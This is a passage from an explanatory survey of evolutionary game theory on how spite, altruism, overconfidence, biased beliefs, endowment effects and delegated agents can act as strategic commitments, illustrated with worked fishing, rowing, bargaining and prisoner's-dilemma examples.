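Now a newcomer arrives who puts a weight of −½ on his neighbour's fitness. His best response is 5 − y/8, so he gives way only half as much when his neighbour fishes more, because cutting back would leave more fish for someone he would like to see do badly. The two responses meet where he chooses about 4.52 and his neighbour about 3.87. He earns

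$$\left(10 - \tfrac{3.87}{2}\right)\times 4.52 - 4.52^2 \approx 16.02,$$

while the neighbour earns about 14.98. Since the residents earn 16 from one another, the spiteful newcomer does better than they do, and spite invades. He isn't trying to maximise his own fitness, and he ends up with more of it than those who are.

But people with a weight of −½ are too spiteful to take over the population. When two of them meet, each chooses 4.44 and earns 14.81, which is less than a fitness-maximiser earns against one of them. If these were the only two types, the spiteful type would grow to about 13% of the population and level off.

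To find the weight that is stable, suppose everyone has the same α and one newcomer's weight differs slightly, so that she fishes a little more. This changes her fitness directly, by an amount A for each extra unit of effort. It also changes her neighbour's effort by b, the slope of his best response, and each unit of his effort changes her fitness by B. No small difference in weight can help her if

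$$A + bB = 0.$$

But a resident's own preferences already balance something very similar. For a resident, the direct effect of a little more effort, plus α times its effect on the neighbour, comes to zero. When both put in the same effort, a unit of hers does as much to his fitness as a unit of his does to hers, so that effect is also B, and A + αB = 0. The two conditions agree only if α = b. Since b is k(1 + α)/2, this gives

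$$\alpha = \frac{k(1+\alpha)}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha^* = \frac{k}{2-k}.$$

The stable weight makes people act as if they had calculated their partner's reaction, as Stackelberg's leader does, although they are only acting on a liking or a dislike. Alger shows that people with any other weight between −1 and 1 earn strictly less when they are rare among people who have α*.

For the lake, α* is −0.2. Everyone chooses about 4.17, where one more unit of effort would cost a person 0.42 directly. But it would also make the neighbour cut back by 0.2, and each unit he gives up is worth about 2.08 to her, which brings back the 0.42. A newcomer with any other weight does worse:

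| Newcomer's weight | Newcomer's effort | Neighbour's effort | Newcomer's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.49 | 4.10 | 15.53 |
| −0.2 (same as everyone) | 4.17 | 4.17 | 15.625 |
| 0 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 15.58 |
| +0.5 | 3.38 | 4.32 | 15.07 |

The newcomer with weight 0 cares only about his own fitness but ends up with less of it than the mildly spiteful people around him. When they fish hard, he cuts back too readily, and they benefit.

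Everyone would be better off without the spite, though. Comparing only fitness-maximisers and people with a weight of −0.2, a person earns:

| | Neighbour's weight is 0 | Neighbour's weight is −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own weight is 0 | 16 | 15.58 |
| Own weight is −0.2 | 16.07 | 15.625 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which people inherit their moves. Spiteful people earn more against either kind of neighbour, so they take over, and average fitness falls from 16 to 15.625.

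In the boat, where k is +½, the stable weight is +⅓. Everyone rows at 7.5 instead of 6⅔, and fitness rises from 44.4 to 46.9:

| | Partner's weight is 0 | Partner's weight is ⅓ |
|---|---|---|
| Own weight is 0 | 44.4 | 46.5 |
| Own weight is ⅓ | 44.6 | 46.9 |

When an altruist rows with a fitness-maximiser, she earns 44.6 and he earns 46.5. Altruists still spread while they are rare, because their success depends on how they do compared with the average resident, and nearly all fitness-maximisers row with one another and earn 44.4. The altruist earns more than that because her partner knows she is willing to pull hard, which makes him pull harder too.

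Altruism also evolves to a level well below what would be best for everyone. If all rowers cared about their partner as much as themselves (α = 1), each would row at 10 and earn 50. But a newcomer with α = ⅓ would row at 8 while his partner rowed at 9. He would earn 52 and his partner 45, so complete altruism wouldn't last.

### When each one evolves

Alger and Weibull proved in 2012 that the pattern extends beyond these two games. Among preferences of the form w(x, y) + αw(y, x), a stable α must be negative when efforts are strategic substitutes, positive when they are strategic complements, and zero when neither person's effort affects the other's return to effort. Alger states the conditions for this result. Fitness must vary smoothly with effort, each pair must have a single equilibrium that changes smoothly with their weights, and each person's effort must always affect the other's fitness.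 Otherwise, caring about the other person wouldn't change what anyone does. The rule also assumes random matching, so the benchmark is different for relatives who meet more often than chance.

The rule's prediction of altruism or spite doesn't depend on whether effort helps or hurts the partner. Suppose two neighbours maintain a road that both use, and an hour of one's work adds less the more the other has done. Each neighbour's work benefits the other, but their efforts are substitutes, so the rule predicts spite. A spiteful neighbour works less than a selfish one would, because he doesn't want the other to enjoy the road, and the other makes up part of the shortfall. In the lake example, spite instead makes people work too hard.

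Researchers could test this prediction by measuring how much people will give up to help or harm a partner. If they can't measure this directly, Alger suggests comparing people's efforts with those fitness-maximisers would choose. In the lake example the difference is small, 4.17 against 4, so the test would need good data on what people gain from fishing.

The biologist John McNamara and colleagues arrived at similar mathematics by studying animals that repeatedly adjust their effort to a partner's until both settle. Each animal follows a rule of the form x = ρ − λy, where x is its own effort, y is its partner's, and ρ and λ are inherited. Alger points out that a person with weight α follows this rule in the fishing game, with ρ = 5 and λ = −k(1 + α)/2. Someone watching could not distinguish a spiteful fisherman from one with a built-in habit of giving way only slightly. They would behave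 differently if the lake changed, because only the fisherman with preferences could work out a new response.

### Which preferences the modeller allows

Every result so far compares a few types that the modeller picked. In the ultimatum game, the seemingly fair type, who insists on 2 euros, was stable only because the model contained nobody greedier. If a third type, who rejects anything below 3, enters a population of people who insist on 2, proposers offer her 3. She then averages 2.5 euros, half a euro more than the residents get from one another.

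Alger accepts that theory alone doesn't determine the set of possible preferences, and suggests that research on the brain might one day narrow it. Meanwhile, one can check whether a result also holds for a different set. In 2009 Erol Akçay and colleagues used preferences that multiply the two partners' fitnesses instead of adding them, and found that when efforts were strategic complements, partners again made more effort than fitness-maximisers would. This is weaker confirmation than it seems because, as Alger notes, taking logarithms turns their formula into a weighted sum, which makes these preferences closely related to Bester and Güth's. Whether the result holds for quite different kinds of preference is still unknown. If the model admits every possible preference, even the spiteful outcome in the lake is no longer stable.

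### Players who ignore each other or have to learn

The approach also assumes that people always choose the best response to their partner, which makes them exploitable. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton added people who choose a fixed effort and keep to it whoever they meet. In the lake, suppose everyone always fishes at 4. A spiteful newcomer with a weight of −½ chooses 4.5, but his neighbour doesn't cut back, so he earns 15.75 instead of the 16.02 he would earn if his neighbour responded.

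Once such people can enter, a weight of −0.2 is no longer the only possible outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that the population with that weight and the population that always chooses 4 are both *neutrally stable*, meaning that rare newcomers can do as well as the residents but not better. Neither can keep out every newcomer. For example, fitness-maximisers also choose 4 when they meet people fishing at 4, so they do equally well and could become more common by chance. If they exceeded about 38% of the population, a newcomer with a weight of −0.2 could again do better than the residents, because fitness-maximisers give way to it.

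The tie breaks if working out the best response to each partner uses a little energy and following a fixed habit doesn't. In the population with a weight of −0.2, someone who always fishes at 4.17 earns the same as everyone else and saves that energy, so the habit spreads. But once everyone has a fixed habit, nobody adjusts to their partner, and a habit of fishing slightly less does better, since the best response to 4.17 is 3.96. The only habit that no other habit can displace is 4, the equilibrium among fitness-maximisers. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that this is the only stable outcome, however little energy the calculation uses, so neither spite nor altruism survives in a single game.

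People play many games, however, and having a separate habit for each is also a burden. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore penalised strategies for each number a person has to remember. Someone with fixed habits needs one effort level for the lake and another for the boat, while someone who cares about others needs only one weight, α, for both. The researchers simulated populations of ten over 30 rounds. In each round, each member usually switched to the best response to another member drawn at random, and occasionally to a random strategy. They scaled the games down by replacing the 10 in the formula with 1, so that fitness-maximisers earn 0.16 in the lake and 0.44 in the boat.

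With no penalty for extra numbers, most populations settled on fixed habits. With a penalty of 0.0015 per number, every population ended up with people who gave others' welfare a positive or negative weight. The weight was positive when lakes and boats were equally common, perhaps because more is at stake in the boat. Total fitness was highest at that even mix and stayed at that level with up to 70% lakes. With 90% lakes, it was nearly as low as it had been with habits. If the two games were almost identical, or one was very rare, a single habit worked well enough and caring about others disappeared.

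These results make altruism and spite possible again, but they depend on the relative size of two penalties that DiGiovanni and colleagues assumed instead of measuring. The penalty of 0.0015 is only about half a per cent of the average game's payoff, but it is 150 times the penalty they assumed for thinking. They admitted that this ratio might look unrealistic, but argued that people develop the ability to reason only once, while they have to learn a new habit, and when to use it, for every kind of situation. That is plausible, but it doesn't justify a ratio anywhere near 150.

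People may also need time to find an equilibrium, and this can change which preferences spread even when the equilibria are the same for everyone. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* simulates pairs who divide 10 units fifty times. In each round, each player demands 2.5, 5 or 7.5, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 10. Players start with random beliefs about their partner, choose the best demand given those beliefs, and update the beliefs as they see what the partner does. Some players care only about their own share. Others also dislike inequality, so they value an outcome at their own share minus a quarter of the gap between the two shares.

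Every pair, whatever their types, has the same three equilibria: an equal split, and a 7.5 to 2.5 split in favour of either player. An analysis that looked only at equilibria would find little to choose between the two types. But the average totals over fifty rounds differ:

| | Partner is selfish | Partner dislikes inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Dislikes inequality | 236 | 234 |

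People who dislike inequality earn more against either type, so they take over the population whatever their starting share. Two of them usually settle on an equal split within three rounds, while two selfish players take about six and waste more money by making demands that clash or leave some unclaimed. In a mixed pair, the selfish player is also more willing to settle for 2.5, so unequal splits more often favour the partner who dislikes them. Players react only to demands, so they don't need to see each other's preferences. The advantage is small, though, and nearly disappears when the unequal demands are 4 and 6.

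## Biases, beliefs and hired agents as commitments

A spiteful man does well on the lake because he fishes a little harder than a fitness-maximiser would, and his neighbour, knowing this, cuts back. The neighbour responds only to the man's effort, so the reason for it doesn't matter. A man with no feelings about his neighbour would get a similar response if he overestimated how productive the lake was and the neighbour knew it.

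Suppose he believes that each unit of effort brings in τ more than it really does. He chooses his effort to maximise

$$\left(10 + \tau - \tfrac{y}{2}\right)x - x^2,$$

but his fitness is still (10 − y/2)x − x². If the neighbour is a fitness-maximiser, the man ends up at an effort of 4 + 8τ/15 and the neighbour at 4 − 2τ/15. The man loses something by working harder than is worthwhile, and gains something because the neighbour leaves him more fish.

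| Overestimate (τ) | His effort | Neighbour's effort | Loss from extra work | Gain from neighbour's response | His fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 4.05 | 3.99 | 0.003 | 0.027 | 16.02 |
| 0.5 | 4.27 | 3.93 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 16.07 |
| 1 | 4.53 | 3.87 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 16.02 |
| 2 | 5.07 | 3.73 | 1.14 | 0.68 | 15.54 |

A small mistake barely lowers his fitness because 4 was already his best response, and small changes in effort near a best response have little effect on fitness. The loss grows with the square of the mistake, while the gain grows roughly in proportion to it. A mistake a tenth the size therefore causes a hundredth of the loss but still yields about a tenth of the gain.

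### Why some distortion nearly always helps

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that this happens in almost every game of a wide class. They write a player's subjective payoff as fitness plus a distortion, u(x, y) = w(x, y) + B(x, y, τ), where τ measures the strength of the distortion and B is zero when τ is zero. B could stand for spite, overconfidence or a wish for status. When a player with no distortion acquires a slight one, fitness changes at the rate

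$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial x}\frac{dx}{d\tau} + \frac{\partial w}{\partial y}\frac{dy}{d\tau}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of the player's own changed behaviour. It is zero because a fitness-maximiser has already chosen x so that ∂w/∂x = 0. The second term is the indirect effect through the other player's response. On the lake, a unit of the neighbour's effort lowers the man's fitness by 2, and the neighbour cuts back by 2/15 for each unit of τ, so the indirect effect is 4/15. In another game it could be zero only if the other player didn't respond or the response didn't affect the player's fitness, and a slight change in the payoffs would usually make it nonzero. So if types with higher fitness always grow faster, a population can't settle down to fitness-maximisers alone.

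The theorem guarantees only that some amount of the distortion, in one direction or the other, helps the person who has it. Slight altruism does harm in games where slight spite helps. The theorem also applies only where people choose from a continuous range, fitness varies smoothly and others can see the distortion. When people have only a few separate options, a slight distortion often changes nothing. The conscience in Güth and Kliemt's trust game, for example, had no effect below a strength of 0.3. A larger distortion may still help in such games, but "almost every game" does not include the simple prisoner's dilemma.

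### Overconfidence

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, worked out how far overconfidence would spread in games like the lake and the boat. With fitness (10 + ky)x − x², and with every level of over- and underconfidence in some range present at the start, the population converges on

$$\tau^* = \frac{10k^2}{4-2k-k^2}.$$

The stable bias is positive in both games because k is squared in the numerator, whereas the stable attitude to the other player was spite on the lake and altruism in the boat. People on the lake come to overrate each unit of effort by 0.53, and rowers by 0.91. Overconfidence makes people work harder in both games. In response, the neighbour on the lake works less, while the partner in the boat works harder too. When everyone is overconfident, fitness falls from 16 to 15.5 on the lake and rises from 44.4 to 46.3 in the boat.

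*Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (Kyle and Wang, 1997) models two rival traders with private information about an asset. An overconfident trader can make more than a rational opponent, and more than he would if he were rational himself. Kyle and Wang compare his overconfidence to a firm's commitment to a large output. For some parameter values, two investment funds face a prisoner's dilemma in which both hire overconfident managers, though both would be better off with rational ones.

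Researchers have found overconfidence in doctors, engineers, judges and entrepreneurs. Heifetz and colleagues point to some evidence that experienced traders are more overconfident than newcomers, which would be surprising if experience simply corrected mistakes. But traders could also become overconfident by taking credit for their lucky years, and the evidence doesn't show that their overconfidence makes rivals trade less.

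### Attachment to possessions

In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave a coffee mug to every other student in a classroom. The owners wanted about twice as much for their mugs as the other students would pay. Economists call this the *endowment effect*. Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler (2003) argue in *Learning to Like What You Have* that it evolved because it helps people bargain.

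In their model, people who own one good meet people who own another, and each pair trades on the terms given by Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over not trading. Suppose one person has a unit of meat and the other a unit of grain, and each person's fitness is the square root of the meat they end up with plus the square root of the grain. If neither is attached to what they own, they swap half a unit of meat for half a unit of grain, and each has a fitness of 1.414.

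Now let the meat owner feel that each unit of his own meat is worth 0.1 more than it adds to his fitness. Walking away hurts him less, so the terms move in his favour, and he gives up 0.446 of his meat for 0.485 of the grain. He also keeps more meat than is good for him, but for a small attachment the better terms outweigh this. With two possible levels of attachment, 0 and 0.1, a person's fitness is:

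| | Partner unattached | Partner attached |
|---|---|---|
| Unattached | 1.414 | 1.385 |
| Attached | 1.441 | 1.411 |

People attached to what they own do better with either kind of partner, so they spread. Once everyone is attached, they trade only 0.43 of each good and are all slightly worse off than at the start. Huck and colleagues proved that in general people with a negative endowment effect die out, while some positive effect always survives.

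Kahneman and his colleagues found a large gap between what mug owners asked and what buyers would pay, even when a market set the price and owners couldn't gain by being stubborn. On the evolutionary account, people acquired a real taste for their possessions through barter and carry it into settings where it doesn't help them. But Coursey, Hovis and Schulze found in 1987 that the gap shrinks, without disappearing, as people gain experience of a market, so at least part of it may be a bargaining habit that people can unlearn. The model also assumes that each trader can tell how attached the other is to their possessions.

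### Concern for relative success

In 2000, Levent Koçkesen, Efe Ok and Rajiv Sethi found conditions under which players who want to do better than others, as well as to do well themselves, earn more than the fitness-maximisers they play with. In the lake example, this preference is equivalent to spite. A man who adds a quarter of his lead over his neighbour to his own fitness maximises 1.25 times his own fitness minus 0.25 times the neighbour's, which is the same as putting a weight of −0.2 on the neighbour's fitness. The neighbour cuts back, and the man earns 16.07.

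In the boat, the same attitude earns a man 44.0 and his partner 43.3, because both row less hard than usual. Two fitness-maximisers would have earned 44.4 each. So although he earns more than his partner, he does worse than average in a large population of random pairs, and his concern for status dies out. It could spread only where success depends mainly on doing better than the people one plays with, as in a very small group.

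### Useful mistakes about other people

If a fisherman judges the lake correctly but underestimates his neighbour's effort by 20%, his best response is 5 − 0.2y instead of 5 − 0.25y. This is exactly how a man with a weight of −0.2 on his neighbour's fitness behaves, so the fisherman also earns 16.07. Similarly, a rower who overestimates her partner's effort by a third behaves exactly like one who puts a weight of ⅓ on his fitness, so an observer couldn't tell from her behaviour whether she was altruistic or optimistic.

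In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020), Heller and Winter present a theory of such mistakes. Each player has a function ψ that turns the other's real strategy y into a perceived strategy ψ(y), and he plays the best response to ψ(y). In equilibrium, neither player could do better with a different ψ, given how the other would respond to the change. They add two restrictions. First, if the other player does more of something, ψ may get the amount wrong but not the direction. Second, a player cannot respond to a change that his own bias hides from him. If either restriction is dropped, a very wide range of behaviour counts as an equilibrium in many games.

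Which mistaken belief helps a player depends on the game. A rower wants her partner to pull harder, and he will if she does. Overestimating his effort helps her because it makes her pull harder. A fisherman wants his neighbour to fish less, and the neighbour will if the fisherman fishes more. Underestimating how much the neighbour fishes helps the fisherman because it makes him fish more. In both games, the useful mistake is to believe that the other player is doing what one wants, which Heller and Winter call wishful thinking.

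Pessimism about the other player helps when the two players respond in opposite ways. For example, a helper may work harder when the householder works harder, while the householder slackens when the helper is busy. If the householder thinks the helper is slacking, he works hard himself, which makes her work harder too. The helper eases off if she thinks the householder is doing little, and he then does more. Heller and Winter give the business example of a market in which one firm sets its price while the other sets its quantity.

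Every game also has an equilibrium with one stubborn player and one realist. On the lake, the stubborn man believes that his neighbour's effort is 2.86, whatever it really is, so he always chooses 4.29, the effort of the Stackelberg leader. The realist's best response is 3.93. He can't do better by adopting a bias of his own, because the stubborn man would still choose 4.29.

Some experiments fit the theory. In a 2009 study that Heller and Winter cite, Palfrey and Wang found that players forecast their opponents' moves less accurately than outside observers did, and with a systematic bias. Potters and Suetens found more cooperation in games of strategic complements than in games of substitutes, which the theory also predicts. But a mistaken forecast works as a commitment only if the opponent knows about it, and players may also forecast badly because they hope to win. The experiments therefore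 show that the biases exist, but not that they arose for strategic reasons.

### Coarse preferences

People can also benefit from ignoring differences they could see. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a car buyer who treats $20,000 and $22,000 as equally bad, and both worse than $16,000. If the dealer knows this, he has a reason to offer something near $16,000.

In their prisoner's dilemma, a player is also hard to exploit if she treats the 11 from betraying a cooperator as no better than the 10 from mutual cooperation. She still prefers the 1 from mutual defection to the 0 from being betrayed, so she defects against anyone she expects to defect. A partner known to care about the difference between 10 and 11 will therefore get 1 instead of 10.

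This distortion is narrower than spite or overconfidence, since a player can ignore a difference between payoffs but can't prefer the smaller one. Its effects still vary between games. When both players lump payoffs together, each treats the other better than a fitness-maximiser would, so their commitments resemble promises. When only one player does so in a game of strategic substitutes, she treats the other worse, so her commitment resembles a threat. In games of pure conflict, lumping payoffs together doesn't help, because anything that benefits one player harms the other, who would do better to ignore it.

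### Learning that isn't selfish

A learning rule can also act as a commitment if it changes more slowly than the behaviour it produces. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player's strategy gives the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Occasionally, a learner considers a slightly different strategy. A selfish learner adopts it if it raises her own payoff. The other kind of learner usually tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two players' payoffs are about equal, and to narrow the gap when they aren't.

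When cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners end up cooperating, and most end in mutual defection. Most pairs end up cooperating if just one of the two instead follows a rule of trying to raise the total payoff when payoffs are equal. Payoffs are equal under mutual defection, so this learner begins to cooperate now and then. She loses a little at first, but she comes to cooperate more often after her partner has cooperated, and eventually even a selfish partner earns more by cooperating. Her partner doesn't need to know her rule, because he responds only to how she plays.

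When McAvoy and colleagues let the learning rules themselves evolve, selfish learning won if people changed their learning rules about as fast as their strategies. If the rules changed more slowly, other learners could invade a selfish population in most of the standard games. This makes sense if a non-selfish rule acts as a commitment, since a learner who could drop it as soon as it lowered her payoff wouldn't keep it long enough to benefit. But even two learners who keep the rule can get stuck in mutual defection in the stag hunt, because neither can raise their combined payoff alone.

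### Managers paid for sales

A person without a useful bias can hire someone who has one, or pay someone to act biased. Schelling's house buyer did this by negotiating through an agent with limited instructions. In 1987 Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied the idea to companies, where owners decide how to pay managers.

Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 20 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 5 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 5 units, the price is 10 and each earns 25. Now suppose one owner bases her manager's pay 40% on profit and 60% on sales revenue. His pay counts the full price of each unit but only 40% of its cost, so he behaves as if a unit cost 2 instead of 5. He makes 7 units, and the rival, knowing how he is paid, cuts back to 4. The price falls to 9, and the first firm earns 28 while the rival earns 16.

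The rival's owner can do the same. A firm's profit is:

| | Rival's manager paid for profit | Rival's manager paid 40% profit, 60% sales |
|---|---|---|
| Own manager paid for profit | 25 | 16 |
| Own manager paid 40% profit, 60% sales | 28 | 18 |

Both owners therefore reward sales, each firm makes 6 units, and each earns 18. The price drops to 8, which benefits customers. The 40–60 mix is also the equilibrium if owners can choose any mix, because neither can gain by changing hers while the other keeps the same mix. Fershtman and Judd found that the incentive reverses when firms compete by setting prices. Owners then want managers who are reluctant to chase sales, because a firm known to keep its price high encourages its rival to do the same.

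The manager's contract works as a commitment only if the rival knows its terms and the owner can't change them in secret. If the rival keeps making 6 units, an owner who privately told her manager to maximise profit would make 4.5 units and earn 20.25 instead of 18. A published pay scheme is therefore no better as a commitment than a secret one if the owner can quietly amend it.

With a different contract, delegates can help both owners. Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai showed in 1991 that publicly known contracts with agents can support cooperative outcomes that the owners couldn't reach by themselves. A capped bonus might do this in Myerson's prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 30 if both cooperate, 20 if both defect, and 50 for defecting against a cooperator. Each owner pays her delegate a tenth of what she receives, up to 3. Against a cooperator, the delegate gets 3 whether he cooperates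 or defects, so he loses nothing by cooperating. Against a defector, he gets 2 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. His contract gives him the same coarse preferences that Halpern and colleagues describe.

Heifetz and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to delegates. In almost every game of the kind they studied, a player gains by hiring someone whose preferences differ at least slightly from her own.

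### An agent that can only cooperate

The hired agent could also be a computer program. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who choose between two AI systems to act for them. One can only cooperate, and the other does whatever its user wants. Before play begins, each person sees which system the other has chosen, but not what kind of person the other is.

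Ao and Wu use an example prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 in satisfaction from mutual cooperation, so it is worth 6 to them. They prefer to cooperate if they think the other person will cooperate at least half the time. Without AI, and with conditional cooperators making up 40% of the population, nobody can expect that much cooperation. Everyone defects and earns 1, so selection favours neither type.

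Now the restricted AI becomes available. A conditional cooperator who uses it can't defect, and other conditional cooperators see this and cooperate with her. In the equilibrium, 70% of conditional cooperators adopt it, or 28% of the whole population. Selfish people never do. About 31% of all choices are now cooperative, and both types earn more on average than before. But a conditional cooperator averages about 1.3 and a selfish person about 2.1, because selfish people can still defect and earn 5 each time they meet a user of the restricted AI.

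Since selfish people earn more, they become more common, and use of the restricted AI falls. When conditional cooperators make up 30% of the population, 16% of people use it, and when they make up 20%, only 4% do. At one in six, nobody does. Everyone then defects and earns 1 again, and the decline stops. Without the restricted AI, conditional cooperators would have remained at 40%. In general, nobody uses the restricted AI once the share of conditional cooperators falls to

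$$x^* = \frac{P-S}{R+b-S},$$

where b is the extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation.

In the trust game, conscience spread because trustors could see who had one and avoided trustees without it. Here a user shows her opponent what she will do but learns nothing about him, and she can't respond if he defects. The programs in a 2004 model by Moshe Tennenholtz are better protected because they can read one another before acting. A program can cooperate with programs like itself and defect against the rest, which makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

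Ao and Wu also change their assumptions one at a time. In one variation, people notice which AI the other person uses only with probability ρ, which has to be above one third in the example. Fewer opponents then cooperate in response to the restricted AI, so people give it up sooner, when the share of conditional cooperators falls to x*/ρ. If people notice half the time, the decline stops at one third instead of one sixth, so conditional cooperators keep a larger share of the population when their commitment is harder to see.

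A restriction that occasionally fails has the opposite effect. If a user can get around it one time in five, conditional cooperators still expect enough cooperation from her to cooperate themselves. She can also sometimes defect, which helps her against selfish people, so the restricted AI remains attractive for longer. The share of conditional cooperators then keeps falling until it reaches one in seven of the population.

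People may also be able to refuse a partner after seeing which AI he uses. If the payoff from walking away is below 3, there is an equilibrium in which everyone adopts the restricted AI and refuses anyone who hasn't. Even selfish people adopt it, because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Everyone gets 3, and the share of conditional cooperators stops falling. But in some other equilibria selfish people still do better than conditional cooperators, and the reverse never happens. If the payoff from walking away is 0.5, the share of conditional cooperators can fall to one-twelfth of the population, whereas without a right to refuse it stops falling at one-sixth. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium people would reach.

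## How the results depend on seeing other people's preferences

Nearly every disposition described so far helps its owner because other people can see it, and most of the models compare only a few types. In 2007 the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya relaxed both assumptions. In their model people can have any preferences over the outcomes of a game, and each player sees the other's preferences with probability p. Otherwise the player knows only how common each type is. One player may see the other's preferences while the other doesn't see theirs.

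Pairs from a large population meet at random and play an equilibrium, given what each has seen of the other's preferences. Dekel and colleagues call a population stable if all its types earn the same fitness and a few newcomers with any preferences can neither earn more than the residents nor change the residents' behavior much.

### When everyone can see

If p is 1, a stable outcome must be *efficient*, meaning that no other strategy would give people more if everyone used it. In Myerson's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 20 from mutual defection and 30 from mutual cooperation, while a lone defector gets 50 and the partner gets nothing. Suppose everyone defects until a few newcomers arrive who value mutual cooperation at 60 instead of its fitness value of 30, but otherwise care only about fitness. They prefer cooperating with a cooperator (60 against 50) and defecting against a defector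 (20 against 0), so they cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. If they make up 1% of the population, their average fitness is 20.1 while the residents' is 20, so they spread.

These newcomers profit only from meeting their own kind, as residents treat them exactly as they treat other residents. Schelling's bargainers gain in a different way, as does the spiteful fisherman, who profits because his neighbour responds to his spite by cutting back.

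The argument comes from *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990). Robson imagined newcomers with a costless signal that residents don't notice. The newcomers play the residents' strategy against anyone who doesn't give the signal and a better one against anyone who does. He called this a secret handshake and applied it to games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, such as the stag hunt, where someone who gives the signal has no reason to cheat afterwards.

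Handshakes also undo some of the earlier results. When preferences could differ only in the weight people put on a neighbour's fitness, people at the lake evolved to be mildly spiteful, fishing at 4.17 and earning 15.6. If any preference is possible, newcomers can fish at 4.17 beside a resident but at 3⅓ beside each other, and earn 16.7 when they are together.

Alger and Weibull give an example in which people who always fight can spread because others can see their preferences. Two people who both fight get −1 each, and two who both yield get 2 each. If only one fights, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 0. Fitness-maximisers fight each other two times in three and average 0.67. But they yield to someone they know will always fight, so always-fighters spread until there are ten of them for every three fitness-maximisers, and everyone averages 0.15. This mixture is stable if the only other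 type always yields, but not if people who don't care how the game turns out can enter. Those people can behave like fitness-maximisers towards the residents and yield to one another, which earns them 2 each when they meet.

### Cooperation that needs certainty

The handshake argument explains why mutual defection can't last when people see each other's preferences, but it doesn't show that mutual cooperation can last. Suppose everyone in Myerson's game cooperates and gets 30, and the residents will cooperate with anyone who is at least 90% likely to cooperate. A newcomer who is indifferent between all outcomes may cooperate exactly 90% of the time. The residents still cooperate with her, and she gets 50 whenever she defects, so she averages 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 50 = 32. If the residents tolerate only a 1% chance of defection, she can still average 30.2, which is more than 30.

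So the residents must defect if there is any risk that the other person will, yet be willing to cooperate with someone who is certain to cooperate. Only one kind of preference meets both conditions, and it is one of Halpern and colleagues' coarse preferences. A person with it is indifferent between cheating a cooperator and cooperating with one, but strictly prefers to defect if there is any chance that the other will. Two such people can cooperate, because neither prefers to switch, and a newcomer who sometimes defects gets at most 20 from them.

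This cooperation breaks down if people sometimes fail to see each other's preferences, however rarely. Suppose the probability p of seeing a partner's preferences is 0.99 and one person in a million is a defector. A resident who hasn't seen his partner's preferences can't be certain that his partner will cooperate, because the partner might be a defector, so he defects. A resident who recognises her partner as one of her own kind knows there is a 1% chance that he hasn't seen her preferences and will defect, so she defects too. Everyone then gets 20.

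A more tolerant type would survive these lapses, but a newcomer that defects just often enough would exploit it. Universal cooperation is therefore stable only when p is exactly 1.

### When nobody can see

At the other extreme, where p is 0, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in fitness. Ely and Yilankaya had already proved, in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, that the population's overall behaviour must be such an equilibrium. When preferences are hidden, people can't treat a newcomer differently, so everyone faces the same mixture of behaviour. If the residents weren't choosing a response to it that maximised fitness, a newcomer who cared only about fitness would do so and have higher fitness than they do. Dekel and colleagues add that every *strict* equilibrium, in which each player would lose by switching, is stable when preferences are hidden, even if it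 is inefficient.

In the lake example, whether spite survives depends on whether people can see each other's preferences. Among people who put a weight of −0.2 on each other's fitness, a fitness-maximiser whom they recognise earns 15.58, slightly less than their 15.625. If they can't tell him apart, they fish at 4.17 as usual, he chooses 3.96, and he earns 15.67, so spite dies out. It can't return either, because a spiteful newcomer among fitness-maximisers would fish at 4.2 while his neighbour stayed at 4, and would earn 15.96 instead of 16.

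The result concerns behaviour, and people's motives may still vary. In the prisoner's dilemma, a person who defects out of hatred earns as much as one who defects out of greed, so selection favours neither.

*On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) reached a similar conclusion about the preferences themselves. When people can't see each other's preferences, those who care only about their own material payoff resist newcomers with other preferences in essentially any standard setting, and in many settings they take over from any starting mixture. This holds only if the population divides into a large number of groups to play.

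In a small population, rejecting unfair offers can be an advantage even when proposers can't see whom they are facing, because nobody plays against herself. Suppose six people pair up at random to divide 10 euros, and each proposes once and responds once. Five of them accept any offer above zero and one rejects anything unfair. Everyone offers 1 and keeps 9, since at most one of the other five will refuse. The woman who rejects unfair offers always has her own offer accepted, so she gets 9 as proposer and nothing as responder. Each of the others proposes to her one time in five, and so averages 7.2 as proposer and 1 as responder, or 8.2 in all.

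Refusing an unfair offer costs the responder 1 euro but costs the others an average of 1.8, so she ends up with more than they do. In a group of ten everyone gets 9 on average, and in a larger group she does worse than the rest. The taste for punishing unfair offers survives this way in Huck and Oechssler's model. It needs no commitment, because she gains relative to others by lowering their earnings, not by changing their offers.

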